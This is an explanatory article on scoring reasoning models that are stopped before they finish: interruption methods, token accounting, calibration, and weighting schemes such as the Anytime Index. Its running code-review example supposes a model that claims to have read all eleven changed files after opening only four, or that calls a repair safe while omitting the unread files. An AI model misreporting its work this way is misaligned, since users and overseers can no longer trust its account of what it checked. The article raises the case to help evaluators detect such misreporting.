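# Scoring AI answers given before they can be checked, under a limited compute budget

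## What an anytime answer is and what has to be scored

An anytime answer is the answer a computer system gives when it is stopped before it has finished its work, for example by a deadline or a spending limit. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied such answers since the late 1980s. The subject has become relevant again with language models that reason at length before they reply, because users often cannot wait for them to finish.

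Suppose a company's payment system is down, and a programmer who has written a repair asks a language model to review it for errors. Before the model finishes, the programmer tells it to answer now. The model replies that the repair is safe to install, that it is 80% confident, and that it has read all eleven changed files. The programmer has ten minutes to decide, but the full set of tests takes three hours, so the programmer can't find out in time whether the review is right or whether 80% was a sensible figure. An evaluator has to determine separately, over many cases, how far such replies can be trusted.

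### Algorithms that can stop at any time

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, coined the name "anytime algorithm" for a program that can pause and resume with almost no overhead, returns some answer whenever someone stops it, and gives answers that improve in a well-behaved way as it computes for longer. They thought the usual question in computer science, how long a program needs to reach a correct answer, was the wrong one for a robot under time pressure. Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt, with a partition hiding part of the belt. The robot has to classify each object and react to it once it clears the partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. A longer look makes a correct classification more likely, but "having the right answer too late is tantamount to not having it at all". Objects arrive irregularly, so the time for thinking varies.

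Suppose a route planner has to find a short tour of twenty addresses for a van. It starts with the addresses in the order they came in, which gives a usable tour of, say, 100 kilometres. It then removes two legs, reconnects the loose ends the other way round and adds up the new length. It keeps the change only if the new tour is shorter, then tries another pair of legs. The tour might be down to 84 kilometres after one second, 76 after two, 72 after four and 71 after eight. The driver could leave after two seconds with a decent route or wait the full eight for a slightly better one.

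The budget is the computation a system may spend before answering, which for the planner is the time the driver allows. A quality curve, called a performance profile in the older literature, plots the average quality of the planner's tours over many sets of addresses against the budget. Dean and Boddy drew curves of several shapes. A conventional program that prints nothing until it has finished has a curve that stays at zero and then jumps to its final value. The route planner's curve shows diminishing returns, since each extra second saves less distance than the one before. A robot that has to reason about several objects can use such curves to divide its computing time. It should give the next slice to the object whose curve is steepest at that point.

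The theory assumes that Q(t), the quality of the solution after time t, never decreases as t increases (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002, *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*). The route planner satisfies this assumption because it stores the shortest tour found so far. It can compare two tours by adding up their distances, without knowing the best possible tour.

In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz reached similar ideas a year before Dean and Boddy, with medical decisions in mind. Horvitz observed that theorists of computation treated a result as either complete and valuable or missing and worthless, although a partly sorted file already has some value. Horvitz wanted the value of a result to rise continuously with the resources spent on it, and to fall gradually when resources ran short. But a program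 that keeps usable partial results typically takes longer to reach the complete solution than one that doesn't.

Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, divided anytime algorithms into two kinds. An interruptible system, such as the route planner above, can be stopped at any moment without warning and still give an answer. A contract system has to know its budget in advance. For example, a different planner, told that it has eight seconds, might spend six dividing the city into districts and the last two joining the addresses into a tour. It may produce an excellent route at eight seconds, but a driver who interrupts it at five gets nothing. Contract systems are often easier to build, and a programmer can imitate an interruptible system by running contracts of increasing length, with a bounded loss of speed. The distinction matters to evaluators because a system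 that knew it had 2,000 steps faced a different task from one that was cut off at 2,000 without warning, even though both used the same number of steps.

By the time Zilberstein (1996) surveyed the field in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, it had settled on serving problems where computing the best answer is either infeasible or not worthwhile. It had also found that answers can vary in several kinds of quality. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, listed certainty (how likely the result is to be correct), accuracy (how close it is to the exact answer) and specificity (how much detail it gives). A travelling-salesman tour improves in accuracy, while a code review may improve in specificity, from "there is an error in the refund module" to the faulty line, and both statements can be true.

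### What changes with a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. It writes the trace in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and evaluators usually count the budget in reasoning tokens. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) used the token count as a stand-in for time because an experimenter can control and reproduce it, whereas delays on a provider's servers vary. The token count is only a rough stand-in across models, since a token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one.

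A stop is a budget at which the evaluator demands and scores an answer. Wu and colleagues let several openly available models finish their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems, then cut each trace at points between 10% and 90% of its length and forced an answer at each point. Accuracy generally rose with how much of the trace was kept, and they concluded that the models behave "almost like anytime models". They could not run the same test on closed commercial models because the interfaces did not let users interrupt the reasoning.

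A reasoning model lacks much of what makes the route planner dependable. First, the planner always holds a complete tour, while a model halfway through a trace has only text that may or may not contain an answer. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues (2026) gave a medical model 434 descriptions of maternal and child-health cases and capped its first attempt at 3,000 tokens. In 94 cases the model produced no answer that the scoring program could accept. The researchers searched those 94 unfinished traces with a fixed set of rules and found an explicit diagnosis in 75. When asked to finish, the model returned the same diagnosis in 67 of the 75. Scoring all 94 as zero would therefore have treated some undelivered answers as missing. However, a grader accepted only 41 of the 75 diagnoses as correct.

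Unlike the route planner, the model also does not keep a verified best solution and discard worse ones. In one example from *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a model with a budget of about 4,000 tokens correctly answered 220 to a combinatorics competition problem. With 8,000 tokens, it rechecked its work, wrongly concluded that it had overcounted, and changed the answer to 198. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses the term "harmful overthinking" for cases where a model reaches a correct answer, continues reasoning, and ends with a wrong one.

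How often a model reaches a right answer and then loses it depends on the model and on how the experimenter counts. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) generated eight fresh chains of reasoning on each of 367 problems and found that 100 of the 2,936 chains, or 3.4%, were right early and wrong at the end. Ten problems accounted for 40% of these losses. Some apparent losses occur only because the model reached its token limit before stating an answer. When *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) excluded such runs, the rate of lost answers fell but remained substantial. For 86–94% of the affected questions, only one of the four models tested lost the answer.

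These losses are compatible with the rising curves that Wu and colleagues saw. If a larger budget repairs ten answers in a hundred and spoils three, the average rises by seven points, but three users get a worse answer for having waited. The average can also fall. In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), some models scored lower at the largest budget than on average across all budgets. Much of the time, extra reasoning doesn't change the answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of the trace and found that a small model, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer in only 32% of queries. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. A trace that is still growing is therefore weak evidence that the answer will change.

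A developer can save every intermediate answer and return the best one only if there is a way to tell which is best. Tours can be compared by adding up the distances in each. For proofs, diagnoses and code reviews, there is usually no test that takes so little compute, and the obvious substitute is the model's own confidence.

That substitute can be judged by its calibration, meaning how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. Suppose a model calls ten repairs safe, each with 70% confidence. If seven prove safe, its confidence matched its record, but if only four do, it was overconfident. Ten forecasts are too few to prove much, though. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose claims each have an independent 70% chance of being true, will get exactly seven out of ten right only about 27% of the time, and five or fewer about 15% of the time. A well-calibrated reviewer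 can also be unhelpful. If seven of the ten repairs are safe, a reviewer that gives all ten 70% is calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the three bad ones. A reviewer that gives the good ones 100% and the bad ones 0% is just as well calibrated and far more useful. Proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster its best expected score for stating its real estimate, take into account both calibration and the ability to distinguish good repairs from bad ones.

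The evidence is mixed on whether models can estimate how good their current answer is. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained to follow instructions often assign high confidence to wrong answers. But *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity could predict from the first few reasoning tokens whether the answer would be right, even after controlling for problem difficulty. Both findings can be true, because the classifiers may detect a signal that isn't reflected in the model's stated confidence, and the user sees only the stated confidence.

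### Four things an evaluator can score

The reply about the payment repair contained an answer ("safe to install"), a confidence (80%) and an account of the work done (all eleven files read). It also reflected a decision to answer at that point rather than keep working or decline. Each of these four can be good or bad independently of the others. If only correctness is scored, a reviewer that skimmed one file and guessed right gets the same score as one that read all eleven and answered correctly.

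To score an answer, the evaluator compares it with a reference answer, which may be the truth, a result that arrives later, or the verdict of another judge who can be wrong. Scoring confidence requires many cases, for the reason the ten forecasts showed.

The decision to answer or continue can be scored only when the system had a choice. In the opening case the programmer gave an order, so the model made no such decision. If the model had been free to ask for more time, Horvitz's accounting would apply, in which the net value of further computation is the expected improvement in the result minus the cost of the delay. Suppose a correct review is worth $5,000 more to the company than a wrong one, and ten more minutes would raise the chance of a correct review from 80% to 90%. The expected gain is $500, so the model should keep working if ten minutes of lost payments cost $300 and answer now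 if they cost $800. Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) added that the best time to stop also depends on how well the system can estimate the quality of its current solution. A model with badly calibrated confidence will therefore tend to stop at the wrong time, even if it weighs the costs sensibly.

The account of the work has a precedent in *Anytime Algorithm Development Tools* (Grass and Zilberstein, 1995), which describes software whose data carried a record of the program's progress. A database, for instance, could record how far certain columns were sorted, what remained to be done and how long that would take. The program updated this record as part of each step. A reasoning model's progress report, its own account of what it has done, what it has checked and what remains, is more generated text, and no mechanism ensures that it matches the work. If the model opened four of the eleven files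 and reports reading all eleven, that is an overclaim, because its own record contradicts the report. If it calls the repair safe without mentioning the seven unread files, that is an omission.

### Why an answer goes unchecked

The programmer did not have time to check the review. The tests existed, and three hours later their results would have been available for whatever they covered. An evaluator in this position only needs to wait, or to use old cases whose outcomes are already known.

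Other answers go unchecked for lack of compute. A long enough search would determine whether a tour through several thousand addresses is the shortest possible, but it may take more compute than anyone is willing to use. In such cases, an evaluator can run the full check on a sample of cases and score the quick answers against the results. The check has to settle the question, as an exhaustive search or a formal proof would. A longer run of the same model is a poor substitute because models sometimes reason their way from a right answer to a wrong one.

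For some claims, no reference answer is available. Nobody can mark a model's opinion on an open conjecture as right or wrong until the conjecture is settled, and experienced engineers may never agree on whether a piece of code is well designed. More time and money will not by themselves produce a reference answer, so the evaluator has to rely on other judges, with their own errors, or test whether the model's claims are consistent with one another.

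A single reply can mix all of these. Nobody could check whether the repair was safe until the tests ran, and whether it was well designed may never be settled. The model also claimed to have read eleven files, and a log of the files it opened would have shown within seconds if it had skipped any.

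## How to stop a model and obtain its answer

The programmer stopped only one review, but an evaluator has to stop the same model on many reviews with known outcomes, the same way each time. With an open model, which evaluators can run on their own machines, this takes five steps: choosing the stops, cutting the trace at each one, closing the reasoning block, requesting an answer, and counting every token the model writes after that.

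### From the cut to the answer

Accuracy tends to climb fastest early in a trace, so evaluators often space the stops by doubling. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) used stops at 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. Ding, Yang and Liu sampled one trace, asked for an answer on a copy at each stop, and let the original continue. This works because a model that doesn't know its budget writes the same first 512 tokens whether it will be stopped at 512 or at 2,048, provided the random seed is the same. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that read images and video, also cuts a single sample at different points. Reusing one trace saves compute, and it means that a change between two stops comes from the extra reasoning rather than from a different sample. But evaluators can't measure how much traces vary from a single trace, so a small benchmark still needs several traces per question.

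Open reasoning models write their reasoning between two markers. An evaluator can stop the reasoning at a chosen point by inserting the closing marker, and the model then moves on to its answer. *s1* (2025) introduced this as "budget forcing". The evaluator can also add the words "Final Answer:" after the marker, as *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes. vLLM, a program for running open models, now has a setting that ends the reasoning after a chosen number of tokens. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used this setting because some small models otherwise never stopped reasoning.

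Some evaluators also insert a sentence before the marker. *REChart* (2026) uses "Time is up", and the standard stop phrase for the Qwen3 models mentions limited time. Such a phrase might change the answer by itself. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) checked for this by repeating its cuts with only the closing marker. Other evaluators could do the same on a sample of questions.

In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) stopped seven models on multiple-choice questions at budgets from 500 to 64,000 tokens and requested answers in two ways. For five models, they sent a new request with thinking switched off, containing the question, the unfinished trace and a note that the reasoning had been cut off. They asked for an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, in at most 48 tokens. For the other two, they closed the reasoning block, began the answer with "Answer:"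 and let the model write four more tokens.

They also gave the last 1,000 tokens of each trace to Jev, a separate model that picks among options without writing any text. At a budget of 1,500 tokens, Jev chose correctly 75.8% of the time, compared with 71.7% when the stopped models answered themselves. But Jev scored 68.0% with no trace at all, so part of its lead came from its own knowledge. An evaluator who wants to know how well the stopped model can answer should make that model answer, because a score obtained through a second model measures the two models together.

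Some models can answer either with thinking switched off or after an empty reasoning block, and the choice can change the starting point of the curve. In *S1Arena-MM*, several models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with the empty block than with thinking switched off. A curve that starts with the empty block will exaggerate the benefit of the first few hundred tokens.

### Counting tokens

Reasoning and the final answer need separate token limits. If one limit covers both and nobody requests an answer when it runs out, the score mostly reflects how often the model finished. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a total of 512 tokens for each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. It finished 37.4% of them and got 99.0% of those right. On the rest it scored 31.8%, even though the scoring program would accept the last number in an unfinished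 trace. Its overall accuracy was therefore 56.9%, compared with 93.1% under the same limit with thinking switched off.

A model can run out of tokens before answering even when the limit is generous. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) allowed seven small models 32,000 tokens per programming task. On several combinations of model and benchmark, the model was still reasoning when the tokens ran out in more than half the runs. Across all combinations, 94% of the runs that ended this way contained a repetitive loop. Forcing an answer at a moderate budget raised one model's average accuracy by almost 20 points.

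The evaluator should then count the compute used to obtain the answer against the system's budget. Wang and colleagues counted the original prompt, the reasoning up to the cut and the request for an answer, which has to repeat that reasoning. By their count, forcing an answer at 1,500 tokens came to 38.3% of a full run, and forcing one at 64,000 tokens came to slightly more than a full run.

### Hard stops, requests to hurry and announced budgets

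In a hard interruption, the evaluator ends the reasoning without notice, as when a user presses "answer now" or a machine needs a decision at an unpredictable moment. A request to hurry lets the model decide how to wrap up, as with an impatient user who will still wait a little. With an announced budget, the evaluator states the limit in the prompt before work starts, as for a nightly job that allows 8,000 tokens per file. In Russell and Zilberstein's terms, hard interruption tests a model as an interruptible system, and an announced budget tests it as a contract system.

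Reasoning models often fail to keep to a token budget stated in the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and found that DeepSeek-R1 did not follow them. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Its accuracy was flat across the budgets. Twist and colleagues asked seven models to stay under 8,000 tokens. The request made a substantial difference to only one, which exceeded the limit in 22% of runs, down from 36% without the request.

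The evaluator should therefore plot a score for an announced budget at the number of tokens the model used. Plotting Qwen3-8B's answer at 256 tokens would leave 177 of its tokens uncounted. If the deployment has a real limit, the evaluator should also enforce it with a hard stop, because a user with a deadline gets no benefit from an overrun.

### What happens to interrupted models

Wu and colleagues compared hard interruption with requests to hurry on the same problems. Their main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, and they repeated the tests on larger GPT-OSS and DeepSeek models and on Nemotron-3-Nano. The problems were 500 from GSM8K (school mathematics), the 500 in MATH-500 (competition mathematics), the harder AIME contests of 2024 and 2025, and recent programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. Because AIME has few problems, they ran each one 16 times.

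Each finished trace was cut at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, and an interruption was inserted at the cut. Accuracy after interruption, A(X), is the probability that the model's new answer is correct after a cut at fraction X. Length after interruption, L(X), is the number of tokens the model writes after the cut, including any further reasoning and the answer. A system prompt had told the model that the user might interrupt, but not when.

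The rise in accuracy with longer traces, already described, comes from the hard interruptions. There were a few exceptions, mainly Magistral on AIME and on programming, where some interrupted runs did slightly better than complete ones. However, early cuts on AIME and LiveCodeBench often led to longer answers, sometimes ten times as long as those after full reasoning, because the models kept reasoning in the answer. The researchers call this reasoning leakage. One model wrote pages of deliberation as comments inside its program, including "Not sure. Let's think again."

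Suppose a model normally writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. An evaluator stops the reasoning at 3,000 tokens, and the model then writes a 5,000-token answer. Plotting this result at 3,000 tokens understates the total, which is 8,000. The error is largest at early stops, which are the most important test of an anytime system.

An evaluator can easily detect leakage by recording L(X) and comparing it with the length of answers from uninterrupted runs. To correct for it, the evaluator can plot quality against all the tokens spent or limit the answer's length. Wu and colleagues also tried starting the answer in its final format, such as the box that holds a mathematical result. This tended to shorten the mathematics answers and lower their accuracy, which suggests that some of the accuracy under the gentler method came from work done after the stop. It had little effect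 on programming, where the models could still reason in comments.

Even when the format is forced, a model can give more than one answer, so the evaluator must decide which to score. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, had to box its answer to a puzzle about ages and wrote 12. It then explained the problem step by step and boxed 24, which was correct. A scoring program that reads the last box would mark the interrupted answer correct. The evaluator should either score the first complete answer or count everything the model wrote up to the scored answer against the compute budget.

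When asked to hurry, the models mostly kept their accuracy on easy problems and wrote less. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, some of them abandoned their reasoning within a few tokens, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues call this panic, which they define as ending the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining context. With a cut at 30% of the trace, panic accounted for over 90% of the new errors. They also attribute up to 80% of the lost performance to it. GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of AIME runs at that cut but in only 4.6% at the 90% cut.

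In one case, GPT-OSS had to find the chance that a lottery player who won a prize had won the grand prize. Before the interruption, it had calculated that 115 of the 210 possible draws won a prize and that one of those won the grand prize, so the chance was 1/115. When told to hurry, it repeated the two correct figures but gave the chance as 1/105.

An evaluator who used such a request to find out what a model knew at 30% of its trace would have scored that run as if the reasoning had fallen short. The evaluator can catch this by making three copies of the trace at the cut, then letting one continue, stopping one outright and telling one to hurry. If the first two end correctly and the third immediately ends its reasoning with a wrong answer, the request probably caused the error. The 1% rule is a quick first check. Human labels agreed with it in 90% of 50 sampled runs, and moving the threshold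 between 0.5% and 2% barely changed the rates on AIME. But the rule measures unused context rather than unfinished work, so it can also flag a model that was about to finish anyway.

### Why deployment needs absolute stops

Nobody can stop a live model at 30% of its trace, because the trace's length is unknown until the model finishes. Cutting at a percentage of the trace also gives more compute to problems with longer traces. A 50% cut allows 500 tokens for a 1,000-token trace and 10,000 for a 20,000-token one. The resulting curve shows how answers develop during reasoning, which is what Wu and colleagues wanted to study, but it doesn't show how good an answer a user can expect after 2,000 tokens.

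They checked whether their choice mattered by regrouping the AIME results by absolute length. For several models, interruption had almost no effect on problems with the shortest traces. On problems with mid-length traces, earlier interruption lowered accuracy. It made little difference on problems with the longest traces, since the models usually failed those anyway.

With absolute stops, some runs finish before the stop and keep their own answers. The share of such runs varies widely. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro finished 94% of the questions in one medical benchmark within 1,500 tokens, while Qwen3.8 Flash finished 15% of those in a harder one. An average over all questions includes the runs that finished early, so it can hide most of the effect of stopping. Jev's lead over forced answers was 4.1 points overall but 8.6 points on the questions where the stop cut the run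 short. Alongside the average, an evaluator should report the share of runs cut short and their accuracy.

### Models that cannot be interrupted

Many commercial models hide their reasoning, so it can't be cut this way. As a substitute, Wu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and asked it to write its working in a visible field that they could cut. Leakage and panic appeared there too, but the model performed far below its normal level, so the result is weak evidence about its native reasoning.

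The usual control is an effort setting. In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends low effort for efficient reasoning and the highest level for the hardest tasks that can run in the background. An effort setting resembles an announced budget, but without a specific number. The evaluator can treat each level as a separate contract system and plot its accuracy against the tokens or seconds it used. A hard limit on output is riskier because it usually counts hidden reasoning, so the model can reach the limit before writing any visible text, and the user pays for an empty reply.

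Evaluators can also impose an external deadline. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, and the system rejected any sample whose answer came late. This tests the value of a finished answer that arrives in time, rather than an anytime answer, because a late model contributes nothing.

The main test collected one answer to each of 1,200 decisions, using prompts that allowed 60 seconds, and then applied shorter deadlines to the recorded arrival times. At 2.1 seconds, 45% of the thinking mode's answers were on time. The average answer, on time or late, was worth 0.16 more than rejecting, on a scale where accepting a good sample scores 1. Multiplying the two figures gives a predicted gain of 0.073 per decision, but the real gain was 0.023. On-time answers were worth only 0.05 each and late ones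 0.25, because the model tended to take longest where its answer helped most. Comparing similar cases narrowed the gap, but the prediction was still about twice the real gain. An evaluator should therefore keep each answer's value paired with its arrival time, and score the action in place at the deadline.

Replaying recorded times takes little compute and keeps the answers fixed, but the model can't adapt to the shorter deadline. Making a new call for each deadline lets it adapt, but any change in the results then combines the effects of different answers and different timing. Response times also depend on the server. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the load on one graphics processor from 8 simultaneous requests to 56, the share of Qwen3-8B's thinking-mode answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

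They also tried requesting a fast answer and a thinking answer together, using the thinking answer if it arrived in time and the fast one otherwise. Averaged over five deadlines, this did slightly better than either mode alone, at 1.78 times the cost of thinking alone. Requesting both lets a closed model provide an answer by an early deadline. The classical theory of contract systems extends the idea to any deadline and quantifies the overhead.

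### Running a contract system on doubling budgets

The standard way to make a contract system interruptible is to run it with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting afresh each time, and return the answer from the longest run that has finished. The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends, when the system has spent the compute but has nothing to show for it. If the first run gets 1,000 tokens, the worst cases are these:

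| Run about to end | Total tokens spent | Longest finished run | Share of spending behind the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 4,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 29% |
| 8,000 | 15,000 | 4,000 | 27% |
| 16,000 | 31,000 | 8,000 | 26% |

The share of tokens that went into the answer approaches a quarter but never falls below it. The share is larger when the interruption comes just after a run ends. At 15,000 tokens, the 8,000-token run has finished, so slightly more than half the tokens used went into the answer.

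The factor of four is called the acceleration ratio. The interruptible version needs a processor up to four times as fast to guarantee the same quality as a contract algorithm given the deadline in advance. If each budget is b times the last, the ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is lowest at b = 2, where it equals 4, and rises to 4.5 when b is 1.5 or 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that no schedule achieves a ratio below four on a single processor. López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014), in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, determined the best possible ratio for any number of problems and processors.

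Running calls in parallel on more processors reduces the delay but costs more money. Bernstein and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of about 2.6 for two processors. Two processors use tokens twice as fast as one, however, so in the worst case less than a fifth of all the tokens go into the answer.

A comparison of the two kinds of system should therefore match how they will be deployed. Suppose a contract model scores 70% when promised 2,000 tokens, 78% when promised 4,000 and 84% when promised 8,000. Another model scores 80% when stopped without warning at 8,000. If users always know they have 8,000 tokens, the contract model is better, with 84% against 80%. If users may interrupt at any time, the contract model has to run on the doubling schedule. After 8,000 tokens in total, its longest finished run is the 4,000-token one, so it scores 78% and the other model is better. If interrupted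 just before 7,000 tokens, the contract model would score only 70%.

The guarantee covers the amount of compute behind the answer. It extends to the answer's quality only if longer runs never give worse answers. Longer runs of reasoning models can give worse answers, so an evaluator should run the schedule and score it rather than infer its accuracy from the contract model's curve. The loss also depends on each run starting from scratch. If an open model can be stopped, asked for an answer on a copy, and then allowed to continue its original trace, it repeats none of its reasoning and uses extra compute only to produce the extra answers.

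## How to score answer quality across budgets

An evaluator can score the answer at each stopping point and plot the scores as a quality curve. Most studies then reduce the curve to one number: the accuracy at a single budget, the average over several budgets, or the area under the curve. An evaluator who chooses any of these numbers is making an assumption about when users will stop the system.

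Suppose a model has to find the faulty line in each of a large set of programs, and the evaluator already knows where the faults are. The evaluator stops the model without warning at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Its accuracy at those stops is 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40. It does worse at 8,000 tokens than at 4,000 because further reasoning leads it to abandon some correct answers.

### How much each stop counts

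Let P(b) be the probability that a user stops the system at budget b, and Q(b) the average quality of its answers there. The quality a user can expect is then

S = Σ P(b) × Q(b)

where the sum covers every stop. Reporting only the accuracy at 8,000 tokens amounts to setting P(8,000) to 1, as if nobody ever stopped the model sooner. A plain average gives each of the four stops a probability of one quarter.

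The area under the curve also assigns probabilities to the stops, though less visibly. The evaluator joins neighbouring points with straight lines, so each interval adds its width times the mean accuracy of its two endpoints. For the fault-finding model, the three intervals add 1,000 × 0.35, 2,000 × 0.55 and 4,000 × 0.50. Dividing the total of 3,450 by the range of 7,000 tokens gives an average height of 0.493. Each stop's weight is half the combined width of the intervals it borders, divided by the range. The 4,000-token stop therefore has a weight of 3,000/7,000, or 43%, while the 1,000-token stop has only 7%.

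On a logarithmic token axis, every doubling has the same width. The three intervals contribute areas of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.50, so the average height is 1.40 ÷ 3 = 0.467. This axis suits users who are as likely to stop between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens as between 4,000 and 8,000. The ordinary axis suits users who are four times as likely to stop in the later interval.

| Score | Weight at 1,000 | Weight at 2,000 | Weight at 4,000 | Weight at 8,000 | Result |
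|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the last stop | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.400 |
| Plain average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.425 |
| Area, logarithmic axis | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% | 0.467 |
| Area, ordinary axis | 7% | 21% | 43% | 29% | 0.493 |

The choice of weights can change which of two systems scores higher. A second model that finds the fault 45% of the time at every stop scores 0.45 on all four measures. It beats the first model on last-stop accuracy and the plain average but loses on both area measures.

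A developer with usage records can estimate the weights instead of assuming them. If 40% of users stop the model at 1,000 tokens, 30% at 2,000, 20% at 4,000 and 10% at 8,000, the model's score is 0.39, lower than any figure in the table. The formula holds only if the stopping time does not depend on the question. If users tend to stop the model early on hard programs, the evaluator needs separate weights for easy and hard ones, for the same reason that Barazandeh and colleagues had to keep each answer's value paired with its arrival time.

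A model's accuracy with no token limit is a poor guide to its accuracy on a limited budget. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models at budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and with practically no limit. How well a model held up under a tight budget depended more on how many tokens it normally used than on its unlimited accuracy. The models normally used between 4,844 tokens per question (Gemini-3-Flash) and 18,099 (Qwen-3.6-Plus).

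Another way to summarise a curve is to name a budget. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines the minimum sufficient budget as the smallest one at which a model reaches at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy and stays there at all higher budgets. On GSM8K and MATH-500, this was 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested. On AIME, no budget qualified because accuracy never settled. The measure is easy to understand, but it treats uncapped accuracy as the target. If 8,000 tokens counts as uncapped for the fault-finding model, the target is 95% of 0.40, or 0.38, and the minimum sufficient budget is 2,000. A developer who read only that figure would not learn that the model does better at 4,000 tokens than at 2,000 or 8,000.

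### The Anytime Index

Zhang and colleagues proposed the Anytime Index for cases where nobody knows in advance how many tokens the system will get. It is an area on the ordinary token axis, with two changes. It replaces the quality at each stop with Q*, the best quality at that stop or any earlier one, and it divides the result by Qmax, the best quality that any of the compared methods can reach:

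Anytime Index = Σ (interval width × mean of Q* at its two ends) ÷ (range of budgets × Qmax)

The experiments covered seven models (Grok-3, Grok-3-mini, GPT-oss-120B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B) on trip planning, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. The models were stopped every 100 tokens, from 100 to 800 for trip planning and from 200 to 1,600 for the other two tasks. The reported "final" score is the score at the last stop, so on AIME it describes an answer after 1,600 tokens, although a full trace could run to 16,384.

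With ordinary prompts, the average index over the three tasks ranged from 38.7 for GPT-4o to 85.4 for Grok-3-mini, on a scale of 0 to 100. Zhang and colleagues then put pairs of good and bad partial traces in the prompt, one pair for each budget. This raised the average index for each of the seven models, by 1.1 points for GPT-4o and 11.1 for GPT-oss-120B.

The problem with Q* is that it uses the best accuracy so far, so the index carries the fault-finding model's 4,000-token result forward to 8,000 tokens. This gives accuracies of 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.60. The intervals add 350, 1,100 and 2,400, for a total of 3,850. If Qmax is 0.60, the divisor is 7,000 × 0.60 = 4,200, and the index is 0.917. With the answers the model actually gave, the total is 3,450 and the index is 0.821. On the logarithmic axis, the index is 1.50 ÷ 1.80 = 0.833 with Q* and 1.40 ÷ 1.80 = 0.778 with the actual answers.

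The index would also be 0.917 for a model that stayed at 0.60 until 8,000 tokens, or for one that fell to zero. It therefore doesn't measure whether answers get worse as a model keeps reasoning, which is the failure that makes reasoning models risky to leave running.

The effect is large in Zhang and colleagues' own results. On AIME 2024 with ordinary prompts, GPT-oss-120B had a final accuracy of 32.0, an average over the stops of 43.9 and an index of 54.4. Dividing by Qmax doesn't change the index here, because Qmax is 1 (Grok-3-mini reached 100% on AIME with the new prompts). The area under the real curve can be higher than the average because it gives less weight to the first and last stops, but with 15 evenly spaced stops and a last value of 32.0, it can't exceed 45.9. At least 8.5 points of the index therefore come from answers that the model no longer gave.

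The same flaw can reverse a ranking. On AIME, Llama-3.3-70B scored slightly higher than GPT-oss-20B in both final accuracy (17.1 against 16.5) and average accuracy (23.6 against 22.7), but its index was much lower (28.7 against 40.4).

Whether a real system could achieve its best-so-far score depends on how the evaluator takes the maximum. If the evaluator takes it from the average curve, a developer could achieve the score with a simple rule, such as saving the 4,000-token answer and returning it at every later stop. The rule doesn't require checking individual answers, but the developer should choose it on one set of questions and score it on another, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to overstate the true score. If the evaluator takes the maximum for each question separately, the system would have to identify which of its answers was right. The score can then exceed every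 point on the average curve. For example, if five programs in every hundred had a correct answer at 2,000 tokens and a wrong one at 4,000, the best-so-far accuracy at 4,000 would be 0.65, even though the model's accuracy never exceeded 0.60.

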